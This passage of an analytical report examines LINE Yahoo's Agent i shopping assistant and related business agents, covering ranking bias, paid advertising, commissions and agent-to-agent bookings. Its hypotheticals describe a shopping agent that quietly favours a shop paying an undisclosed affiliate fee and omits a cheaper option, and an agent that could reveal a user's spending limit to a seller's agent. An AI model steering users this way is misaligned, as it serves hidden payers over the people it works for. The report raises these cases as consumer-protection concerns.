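Whether the ranking serves the user's interest is harder to judge. Tanaka told Yoshizawa that "optimal" can mean many things and in effect asked what the recommendations were optimal for. Yoshizawa explained how the agent finds latent needs, but did not define an optimal recommendation. Purchases and clicks show what appeals to people before they have used a product, and an attractive photo can increase both. Ratings come after use and are more informative, but they reflect the average buyer. A product ranking also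 can't include the option of buying nothing, which might be the right choice for someone whose kettle only needs descaling.

### Yahoo! JAPAN Shopping and its rivals

Agent i's database also covers rivals of Yahoo! JAPAN Shopping, so LINE Yahoo avoids the most obvious form of favouritism, leaving them out entirely. But including rivals doesn't show that they get an equal position.

The purchase data could unintentionally bias the ranking toward LINE Yahoo's own marketplace. LINE Yahoo can see every order placed there, but when a user leaves for a rival's site, it may see only the click. A kettle that sells equally well on both would then appear more popular on Yahoo! JAPAN Shopping. Rivals could correct this by sharing their sales figures, but Yoshizawa mentioned only that they supply product data.

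LINE Yahoo may also have a growing financial reason to prefer its own marketplace. According to longform.social, a weak secondary source, Yahoo! JAPAN Shopping was due to switch in September 2026 from relying on advertising to taking a share of each sale. The company would then earn money from each sale there and perhaps nothing from sales elsewhere. The planned AI Shopping Memo selects products only from Yahoo! JAPAN Shopping.

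The group may soon own another business that Agent i would have to treat neutrally. LINE Yahoo announced a tender offer for Kakaku.com, with the investment firm Bain Capital as its partner, according to Quartr's *LY (4689) Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026). Kakaku.com runs a price comparison site and the restaurant review site Tabelog. Its data could improve Agent i's comparisons, but LINE Yahoo would also gain a reason to send diners to restaurants that pay Tabelog.

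An outsider could fairly easily test Agent i for favouritism by asking it about 100 products that cost less, including delivery, on a rival site than on Yahoo! JAPAN Shopping, and counting how often it puts the Yahoo! JAPAN Shopping offer first. Faster delivery or another good reason might explain a few cases, but 60 would be hard to explain.

### From a free test to paid advertising

LINE Yahoo began testing advertisements in AI answers on 15 December 2025, four months before it launched Agent i. According to LY Corporation's notice to advertisers (2025), updated on 11 May 2026, the advertisements may appear in Agent i's response area and in the AI answer at the top of Yahoo! JAPAN Search results. The test started on smartphones and used two kinds of shopping advertisement, a product showcase and shopping search ads, which appeared when the system determined that they suited the question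 and answer.

Advertisers paid nothing, but they had little control. LY Corporation left the test out of their performance reports, so a shop might receive visitors who didn't appear in its report. The company would not tell advertisers which questions had triggered their ads or let them opt out. An ad for baby bottles could have appeared beside a parent's question about a baby who wouldn't feed, without the advertiser knowing.

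The free phase has ended for at least some of these advertisements. On 2 September, 鳥栖 (2026) reported in *LINEヤフーがユーザー向けAIエージェント「Agent i」でAIとの対話の文脈に応じた広告配信を拡大、広告主向け課金を開始* that LINE Yahoo had expanded advertising matched to conversations in Agent i and had started charging for shopping search ads and display ads. It is unconfirmed whether advertisers can now opt out or see which conversations their ads appear in.

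In November, 鳥栖 (2026) reported in *LINEヤフーのAI戦略とEC活用の現在地* that LINE Yahoo was still examining advertising and commission models for Agent i. Web担当者Forum reported new advertising spaces on the same day. LINE Yahoo also released Agent i Biz, an AI agent for advertisers, in October, according to 小島 (2026) in *LINEヤフーが法人向けAIエージェント「Agent i Biz」を提供開始、広告・販促の日々の運用を支援*.

Yoshizawa had told the panel in July that the company would rather find a new kind of advertising than fit existing formats into a conversation, but that it would try existing formats too. The first two formats it charged for were both existing ones.

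### Labels

It is unconfirmed how LINE Yahoo labels advertisements in Agent i, and the notice to advertisers does not cover labelling. Labels are likely because Japan has prohibited disguised advertising since October 2023, but that rule applies to the business whose product is advertised, not to the platform that displays the advertisement.

OpenAI has made a clearer commitment for ChatGPT, where advertisements always carry a "sponsored" label and appear separately from the answer. Users can avoid them by paying for a higher plan or by accepting fewer free messages a day. In July, Agent i had no paid plan that let users avoid advertisements. ChatGPT's advertising had reached Japan by 11 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT での広告のテスト* (2026), so OpenAI and LINE Yahoo now compete for some of the same advertisers.

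Earlier in the hearing, Magome pointed out that advertising agencies have always tried to make people respond, and asked when this starts to distort a consumer's choice. Kato replied that this happens when people receive an advertisement without understanding its purpose, and that AI amplifies an old problem. Most people recognise a banner on a news page as an advertisement, but a product in a reply from software that imitates a shop assistant looks much more like advice, so it needs a more obvious label.

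### Advertisements beside a neutral answer

Otsuka asked whether advertisers would influence the AI's suggestions. Yoshizawa firmly replied that neither a company's advertising spending nor its relationship with LINE Yahoo would affect what the AI recommends. Showing advertisements beside an answer is consistent with this as long as the software writes the answer before choosing the advertisement. That order fits the May notice, under which the answer helps determine which advertisement appears.

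Advertising could still affect later answers through the click data. In the invented example, suppose the maker of kettle B buys advertisements that bring 20,000 extra clicks and, at B's usual purchase rate of 4%, 800 extra purchases. B now has 30,000 clicks and 1,200 purchases. Under the same formula, its score rises to 95.8 and A's falls to 77.9. B moves into first place, although its maker bought only advertisements and places in the ranking are not for sale.

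LINE Yahoo could prevent this by ignoring clicks and purchases that come from advertisements. Yoshizawa did not say whether it does, which is the most important detail still missing about paid placement.

The promise also covers only the answer, not the rest of the screen. If an advertisement appears above three recommendations and most people tap whatever is at the top, the neutrality of the recommendations doesn't help them much. Once LINE Yahoo earns money from advertisements, it also has a reason to design an agent whose follow-up questions steer a conversation about a slow kettle towards new kettles. Users would have difficulty noticing this, because each question could seem helpful on its own.

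### Three ways to earn money

Yoshizawa told Otsuka that LINE Yahoo was examining three sources of revenue and had not found the best one. Each would give the company a different incentive.

| Source | Who pays | Helpful incentive | Harmful incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Businesses, to reach users | Keep the service free and widely used | Prolong conversations and turn them towards products |
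| Subscriptions | Users, probably monthly | Satisfy the person asking | Keep useful functions from people who don't pay |
| Commissions | Sellers, after a sale or an application | Suggest things that people really want | Favour dearer goods and sellers that pay more |

Subscriptions fit the user's interest best, but it would be hard to earn enough from them. LINE Yahoo has not announced a price for Agent i. Its old LINE AI Assistant cost 990 yen a month, or 11,880 yen a year. To earn the 110 billion yen a year that the company expects from generative AI, it would need about 9.3 million subscribers at that price, or 77% of the 12 million people who use Agent i on an average day. Earning the same amount from advertising and commissions would take about 25 yen per daily user per day. The target covers all of the company's generative AI, so Agent i needn't meet it alone, but the comparison suggests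 why a service that is free for consumers and paid for by businesses is more likely.

Yoshizawa said people might pay if the AI did enough work for them. If so, a subscription would be easier to sell once Agent i can make bookings and purchases, and people who can't afford one would depend on the version that businesses fund.

Sellers benefit from commissions because they pay only when the agent brings them a customer. In the version Yoshizawa described, Agent i shows neutral information first, and the seller pays a fee if a purchase or contract follows. Even a uniform rate would reward LINE Yahoo for selling more expensive products. At 3%, for example, it would earn 360 yen on a 12,000-yen kettle and 120 yen on a 4,000-yen one. If rates differed between sellers, it would also gain by favouring those who paid the most.

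Keeping commission data out of the ranking software would help protect the ranking, but it wouldn't be enough. Internet companies routinely test two versions of a feature on different users and keep the one with better results. If LINE Yahoo tested two ranking formulas this way and kept the one that earned more, that formula could favour expensive kettles even if it used no commission data. The company would also have to choose between formulas based on something other than revenue, such as how many buyers return the product or regret the purchase.

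A diagram in Yoshizawa's slides places Agent i between users and businesses, as a go-between that also acts on someone's behalf. Users and businesses both benefit when a shopper finds the right kettle, but their interests differ on the price and on whether the shopper needs a kettle.

### The commission Hanako didn't know about

Kato had given the panel a case in which those interests conflict. Hanako, the shopper from the cooking oil case, this time uses an AI shopping agent in her bank's app to buy the household groceries. She sets a budget of 10,000 yen a week, names her preferred brands and shops for staples such as milk and bread, and asks for next-day delivery. The agent orders every week without checking with her, replaces items that are out of stock, and splits the order between shops to get the lowest price.

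One week the agent buys from a cheaper retailer that Hanako did not choose. The retailer pays the agent's provider a small fee for every purchase the agent makes there, under an affiliate contract that nobody told Hanako about.

Hanako paid less than usual, but she can't tell whether the agent chose the shop for its price or for the fee. Suppose, to use invented figures, that her usual supermarket would have charged 9,800 yen, the affiliated shop charged 9,500 and a third shop with no contract would have charged 9,200. Hanako thinks the agent has done well because she saved 300 yen, but she doesn't know she could have saved 600.

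Agent i doesn't place orders, so it could not do exactly this, but it could produce the same result by showing Hanako the 9,500-yen shop and leaving out the third. She would then make the final choice herself, as LINE Yahoo intends, but from a list that was already biased.

Yoshizawa did not respond to this case directly, but the reply to Otsuka about advertisers also applies to it. Yoshizawa argued that if the company let business considerations affect the answers, people would lose trust in the agent and stop using it, and nobody would advertise on a service without users.

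That argument works when people can notice the bias and easily go elsewhere. If Agent i recommended a 9,000-yen kettle that every other site sold for 5,000 yen, shoppers would soon find out, and some would post screenshots. The argument is strongest for popular goods with well-known prices. LINE Yahoo also has more to lose than a new company would, because a scandal over Agent i could damage LINE and Yahoo! JAPAN too.

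Hanako's case is different because the bias is small and she thinks she has gained. Few people would spend ten minutes checking whether they could have saved another 300 yen. Personalised answers make comparison even harder, because two friends who see different kettles can each assume that the agent was responding to their different needs. Leaving is also harder because users can't take Agent i's memory with them and its icon stays in every tab of LINE. LINE Yahoo would receive the extra revenue this quarter, while any loss of trust might take years.

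Yoshizawa made a fair point in comparing Agent i with human staff, who may earn a bonus for selling a particular product. An AI without such incentives could well be more neutral. However, a biased formula would affect everyone who used Agent i to shop, while a biased shop assistant can mislead only the customers they serve. Those customers also generally know that the assistant works for the shop.

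Sakashita said the new questions that agents raise include conflicts of interest, why an agent recommended a product, and which data it used. The simplest protection would be to state beside each product whether LINE Yahoo earns anything from its sale. Hanako could then look for a shop without a contract, and journalists could count how often paying sellers came first. The company's argument about trust would be much stronger if people could find out when the agent was not trustworthy.

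### Users and revenue so far

Agent i had 12 million daily users, according to Quartr's summary of the company's results for April to June 2026. That is 40% more than the 8.6 million that Travel Voice reported for two of its predecessors, but the true growth may be smaller because Agent i also absorbed LINE AI, which the earlier total did not include. It is also unclear whether the figure counts people who tap the icon out of curiosity and leave. The share of people who return the following week would better show whether they find the agent useful.

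LINE Yahoo has not published separate revenue for Agent i. Company-wide revenue for April–June 2026 was 553,987 million yen, up 13.1% from a year earlier, according to LINEヤフー's *2027年３月期 第１四半期決算短信〔ＩＦＲＳ〕(連結)* (2026). Agent i's advertisements probably contributed little or nothing to that revenue, because they were free in May and reports of charging came only in September. Quartr attributes the growth to other factors, including the payment service PayPay and newly consolidated businesses such as LINE Bank Taiwan.

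The media segment grew much more slowly, by 2.6% to 182.0 billion yen. longform.social reports that management had found AI answers displacing 13% of search queries, and it calls LINE Official Accounts the segment's main source of growth. If the 13% figure is right, AI already poses a considerable threat to search, and growth elsewhere in the segment has been hiding it.

Profit for the first half of the financial year fell to 92.9 billion yen, according to dpa-AFX's *LY Corporation H1 Profit Drops* (2026). Shareholders' profit for April to June had been 58.1 billion, up 19.2%, which leaves about 34.8 billion for July to September. These figures don't show whether Agent i is profitable, but a weaker quarter increases the pressure to earn more from a service with 12 million daily users.

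The most encouraging commercial figures are for AI on Yahoo! JAPAN Shopping and don't separate out Agent i. 鳥栖 reported in November that 22% of the marketplace's sales by value came through AI, and that people who used its AI features were 1.7 times as likely to buy as those who didn't. If both figures cover the same features and the average order is the same size, that 22% would come from about 14% of shoppers.

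LINE Yahoo can't credit the AI with the whole difference. Someone who asks detailed questions about a kettle is probably closer to buying one than someone who is just browsing, and might have bought one anyway. To measure the AI's effect, the company could hide the AI features from a random group of shoppers for a month and compare how much each group bought. Comparing how much each group returned would also show whether the extra purchases were good ones.

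## Agents for businesses: LINE OA AI Mode and Agent i Biz

LINE Yahoo has also promised agents to the businesses that may end up paying for Agent i. In its June keynote, the company grouped two products under the name "Agent i for Business". LINE OA (Official Account) AI Mode would give a business, such as a restaurant, an agent that answers its customers. Agent i Biz answers the business's own staff, who might ask why last week's advertisement brought in so few people.

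The group has two other business agents that are easy to confuse with these.

| Product | Who talks to it | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE OA AI Mode | A shop's customers, on LINE | Answers for the shop | Apparently unreleased |
| Agent i Biz | A shop's staff, in a web app | Analyses the market, messages and advertisements | Available since late October |
| LINE AI Reservation | People who phone a restaurant | Takes, changes and cancels bookings | Available since October |
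| ActEngine AI | A company's customers, which can include shops | Handles enquiries and sends sales offers | In use in Thailand since January |

### LINE OA AI Mode

LY Corporation said in its launch release that it planned to introduce LINE OA AI Mode from around summer 2026. The tool would let businesses easily create AI agents on their Official Accounts, and the agents would adapt their messages to each customer's needs. The June keynote showed screens for the tool, with a note that they were still under development.

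LINE Yahoo had apparently not released LINE OA AI Mode by early December. On 17 November, 四谷 (2026), in *検索から「AI相談」へ変わる購買行動。LINEヤフーが発表した「Agent i」「AIモード」「新広告面」など【2026年最新】*, listed "AI Mode" among the company's announcements and described automatic customer service on Official Accounts as part of a new concept. No release notice has turned up, though LINE Yahoo may have begun a quiet trial with a few shops. Even if the planned release "around summer" meant the end of September, the tool was more than two months late.

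LINE is also preparing agents for Official Accounts in Taiwan. It plans to test them with brands from the end of 2026 and aims to launch in the first quarter of 2027, according to 三立新聞網's *讓對話帶動生意！LINE官方帳號邁入AI代理時代 這時推AI代理平台* (2026). The Taiwanese platform is separate and has its own schedule, so these dates are little help in predicting when Japanese shops will get agents.

The price of LINE OA AI Mode, how businesses set up an agent and when staff take over from it are unconfirmed. The keynote's diagram of LINE Yahoo's tool hub includes an "Agent Builder", which may be what businesses will use, but the slide doesn't connect it with LINE OA AI Mode.

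It is also unclear what information the agent would use. A restaurant's agent would need at least the menu, prices, opening hours and table availability. At the July hearing, Yoshizawa told Magome that businesses have no single place to submit such data to LINE Yahoo, and that the method differs between online shops and local businesses, according to the minutes from 内閣府消費者委員会. Restaurants that have to update their holiday hours in several places will probably leave some of them out of date.

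### An egg allergy and a table for four

Suppose a mother messages an Italian restaurant's Official Account at eleven at night. She wants a table for four at seven on Saturday and asks whether her daughter, who is allergic to eggs, can eat the tomato pasta. Any restaurant's agent would have to get both the booking and the allergy answer right.

The agent should answer the allergy question from the restaurant's own allergen list. Relying on a language model's general knowledge is dangerous here, because most tomato sauce recipes contain no egg but the restaurant may use egg in its pasta. If the list marks the dish as egg-free, the agent can quote the entry and its date. It still can't determine whether the restaurant changed its pasta supplier that morning or boils egg and egg-free pasta in the same water.

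The agent therefore shouldn't promise that the dish is safe. It should pass the question to someone in the kitchen, tell the mother when to expect a reply, and hold the table until then. If the handover only worked while staff were on duty, it wouldn't help her at eleven at night, when an automatic reply is most useful.

To make the booking, the agent has to read and change the restaurant's reservation book. If the restaurant also takes bookings by phone and through a restaurant website, all three must use the same book, or two families could arrive for one table. The agent finds a free table, repeats the date, time and number of people, and books the table once the mother agrees. It also has to attach the allergy to the booking, or the cook on Saturday won't know about it.

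LINE Yahoo already sells the booking part of this as a telephone service. LINE AI Reservation answers a restaurant's phone around the clock and takes, changes and cancels bookings, according to ケータイ Watch's *LINE、飲食店の電話予約をAIが代行する「LINE AI予約」開始 月額1万円から* (2026). Setup and the first month are free, and contracts then start at 10,000 yen a month. If a booking call takes three minutes and a waiter earns 1,200 yen an hour (both invented figures), that fee equals the wages for about 167 calls, or five or six a day. A restaurant with fewer calls could still earn back more than the fee if it normally misses calls during the dinner rush.

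It is unconfirmed whether the phone service can handle an allergy question or transfer the caller to a person. The service should at least tell callers they are talking to an AI. One of the 50 complaint summaries Kato examined for the hearing was from a person who received a call from an AI voice and believed it was city hall.

An agent that replies at any hour may also change what diners expect from waiters. When Nomura raised this at the hearing, LINE Yahoo had no official view. At a restaurant with two staff, the agent could handle many routine questions but still leave them a list of difficult ones to answer before lunch.

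### Agent i Biz and who can use it

LINE Yahoo promised Agent i Biz for August but released it about eight weeks late. The fullest account is GameBusiness.jp's *LINEヤフーが法人向けAIエージェント「Agent i Biz」提供開始、広告とLINE公式アカウントの運用を対話で支援* (2026), published on 28 October. It gives no reason for the delay.

The product suits small and medium-sized businesses that already use a LINE Official Account or LINE Yahoo's advertising but have no dedicated staff to run them. GameBusiness.jp reports that it is free to use, although the company's release gives no price. Perhaps the current functions are free and the company has not decided what to charge for later ones. Businesses still have to pay for any advertisements they run.

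Before using Agent i Biz, a business needs a Business ID, LINE Yahoo's login for companies. It must also verify its organisation in Business Manager, LINE Yahoo's administration tool, and accept the terms of use. Staff can then chat with the agent. To ask about its own results, the business must connect its advertising account or Official Account to the verified organisation, and the person asking must have permission to use that account's management screen.

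### What Agent i Biz does, step by step

The first version is a web app with four functions. In the example below, the Italian restaurant uses them to fill its tables on weekday evenings in December. The numbers are invented.

**Market analysis.** The owner asks what people want from a year-end party. Agent i Biz describes trends in aggregated Yahoo! JAPAN search data, perhaps that interest in private rooms starts to rise in early November. GameBusiness.jp considers this data the product's main strength because other companies' analysis tools don't have it. But searches show only interest, not whether people book, and the data will become less complete as people take their questions to AI instead. LINE Yahoo could fill that gap with totals from Agent i conversations, but whether it does is unconfirmed.

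**Campaign planning.** 小島 lists planning among the tasks that staff can do by chat. GameBusiness.jp describes a narrower use, where the agent draws on past results to organise ideas for the next messages. For the restaurant, this might mean a message in the first week of November about its private room, and another to people who responded but didn't book.

**Running the Official Account.** Agent i Biz summarises how many people have added the account and how many opened or responded to its messages. Suppose the restaurant has 2,000 followers. Its Monday message reaches 600 readers and brings 12 bookings, while Thursday's reaches 900 readers and brings nine. If diners book by phone, the agent may have only the readership figures, which favour Thursday's message even though Monday's brought more bookings.

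LINE Yahoo plans to let businesses connect their own AI agents and internal systems to Agent i Biz through MCP, the standard that its tool hub uses. If a business connected its reservation book, the agent could compare messages by how many bookings each one led to. The company also plans an Official Account for Agent i Biz, so that an owner could use LINE instead of the web app to ask about Monday's message.

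**Improving advertisements.** The agent reports the current results of the restaurant's LINE Yahoo advertisements and suggests improvements. It also answers questions about LINE Yahoo's advertising rules. An owner who wants to claim "the best pasta in Nagoya" can check the rules before paying a designer, although a favourable answer may not guarantee that LINE Yahoo will accept the advertisement.

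LINE Yahoo has a conflict of interest here, because it sells the advertisements that Agent i Biz helps to improve. If the restaurant spends 30,000 yen on advertising and gets ten bookings, each worth 2,500 yen after food and wages, it loses 5,000 yen. Better pictures might raise bookings by a fifth, to 12, but the restaurant would only break even. The best advice could be to stop advertising or to advertise elsewhere. At the hearing, Yoshizawa promised neutrality in recommendations to consumers, but LINE Yahoo has not announced a similar rule for advice to advertisers.

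### How much a person has to approve

As GameBusiness.jp describes them, none of the four functions sends a message, changes a budget or starts an advertisement, so staff apparently still do these things themselves. In April, LY Corporation promised support "from strategy formulation to execution", but the first version doesn't seem to cover execution.

LINE Yahoo's June keynote showed how the company might extend the powers of agents that work on its own cloud systems. The agents at first only read information, then make plans for a person to decide on, and later act within set rules, with approvals and a record of what they did. By that standard, Agent i Biz reads and helps to plan. If it begins to send messages, an approval step would take little effort compared with the possible damage, since an owner can check a message in a minute and a mistaken half-price offer to 2,000 followers is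 very hard to withdraw.

### ActEngine AI

ActEngine AI can already send offers. LINE Plus (2026), a group company in South Korea, announced it on 12 March as a platform for large companies that want agents for customer service and sales. The service agent handles a case from the first reply to its resolution. The sales agent analyzes order patterns, visit frequency and sensitivity to discounts, decides whom to approach and when, and writes and sends the offer.

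Its first user was LINE MAN Wongnai, a Thai delivery and transport platform with more than 700,000 merchants. There, the merchants talk to the agents. A noodle shop might ask the service agent about a missing payment and hear from the sales agent about a promotion. LINE OA AI Mode would instead let the shop answer its own diners, and Agent i Biz would help the owner plan an offer but leave the owner to send it.

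LINE Plus reports that the service agent cut the time needed to handle a case by more than 60% and was 16% more accurate than professional human staff. It does not say how many cases it used, how it chose them or who judged the answers. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so if the agent was 16% more accurate, the staff were right at most 86% of the time (100 ÷ 1.16). That suggests difficult questions, a strict definition of accuracy or a weak group of staff.

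The service agent had been in official use for ten weeks at most when LINE Plus announced these results. The company also says the agent can process about 360,000 enquiries a year, which is its capacity, not a count of completed cases. The sales agent had been running for only 14 days, and LINE Plus gives no sales results for it. About 80% of the platform's restaurants are run by one or two people, and human sales teams had concentrated on larger ones. The most useful thing to measure would be whether these small restaurants earn more after hearing from the agent or only spend more on promotions.

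These figures can't be used to predict how LINE OA AI Mode or Agent i Biz will perform in Japan. LINE Yahoo has not published results from business users of either.

### Connect One

Connect One is LINE Yahoo's plan to combine its services for businesses. Travel Voice described it after the company's 2025 business conference. Shohei Niki, a senior product manager, said each brand would have an agent that customers recognise as its own. Customers with questions would go first to that agent in the brand's Official Account, instead of choosing between phone, email and a web form. They could eventually speak to it or show it something on video. A second agent would help staff with marketing, in the screens where they manage their LINE Yahoo services.

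LINE OA AI Mode closely matches the first of these agents, and Agent i Biz the second. LINE Yahoo had also been preparing the accounts and data these agents need. It introduced the Business ID in June 2025 to replace separate logins for LINE and Yahoo! JAPAN, and planned to merge their advertising systems in spring 2026. Without those changes, a restaurant that advertised on both services would have had to compare two sets of results itself.

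At its next business conference, in Tokyo on 27 October 2026, the company presented Connect One as a future "business OS", according to ケータイ Watch's *LINEヤフー、統合基盤「Connect One」を“ビジネスOS”へ* (2026). The name suggests a shared base for a shop's bookings, messages and advertising, much as an operating system is the base for a computer's programs. The company also presented an idea called LINE My App, which would let businesses make apps without writing code.

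A shared base could let the two agents share information, though LINE Yahoo has not announced such a link. If 40 diners a month ask the restaurant's agent for dishes without egg, Agent i Biz could report the total and suggest adding an egg-free dish to the menu. It would need only the total, not the names of diners with allergies. However, a restaurant with its customers, messages and bookings on one company's system will find it hard to leave if prices rise.

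### When a diner's agent meets a restaurant's

LINE Yahoo wants Agent i to connect diners with those restaurants. The diagram in 葭沢's slides puts Agent i between the two but doesn't show whether Agent i would read the restaurant's data, open the restaurant's chat for the user or exchange messages with the restaurant's agent.

Opening the chat is the simplest design. The mother would see everything the restaurant's agent told her, but she would have to explain her request again. If the agents exchanged messages instead, she would explain it only once, but Agent i would have to decide what to pass on. Neither design was possible through "onegai" at its launch, because people couldn't call Agent i into a chat with an Official Account.

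Suppose a woman booking a restaurant for her family of four tells Agent i that she would like to pay about 4,000 yen a head but could go up to 5,000. The restaurant's agent works for the restaurant, which would rather sell the 5,000-yen menu. If Agent i reveals her limit, the other agent can offer that menu first, and the family could pay 4,000 yen more in total than they had hoped. Agent i should share only the 4,000-yen figure.

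Agent i could leave the allergy out of next month's booking, because its memory excluded allergies in July. It could ask about allergies at every restaurant booking and show the mother the full request before sending it. Seeing the request would also let her remove her upper limit if Agent i had included it.

LINE Yahoo would run both agents and might charge the restaurant a commission. An estate agency that acts for both the buyer and the seller of a house has a similar conflict, because they want different prices and the agency is paid only if they agree. Yoshizawa's promise of neutral recommendations doesn't clearly cover what Agent i reveals to a shop or how thoroughly it searches for a better price.

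Kato told the panel that a 2025 report by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, lists dependence on a single platform among the risks of AI for consumers. The risk would be smaller if Agent i could work equally well with other companies' agents. The planned MCP connections are for a business's own marketing and internal systems, so they don't yet provide that ability.

The restaurants that Agent i suggests could also change, even if none of them pays for a higher ranking. Yoshizawa said LINE Yahoo wants its AI to prioritise information that businesses supply through Official Accounts. A restaurant with its own agent would be easier to book too, so Agent i might suggest it ahead of a better restaurant that takes bookings only by phone. If LINE Yahoo charges for LINE OA AI Mode, paying for it would in effect improve a restaurant's chances of being suggested. LINE Yahoo could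 avoid this by having Agent i rank restaurants before checking which ones it can book.
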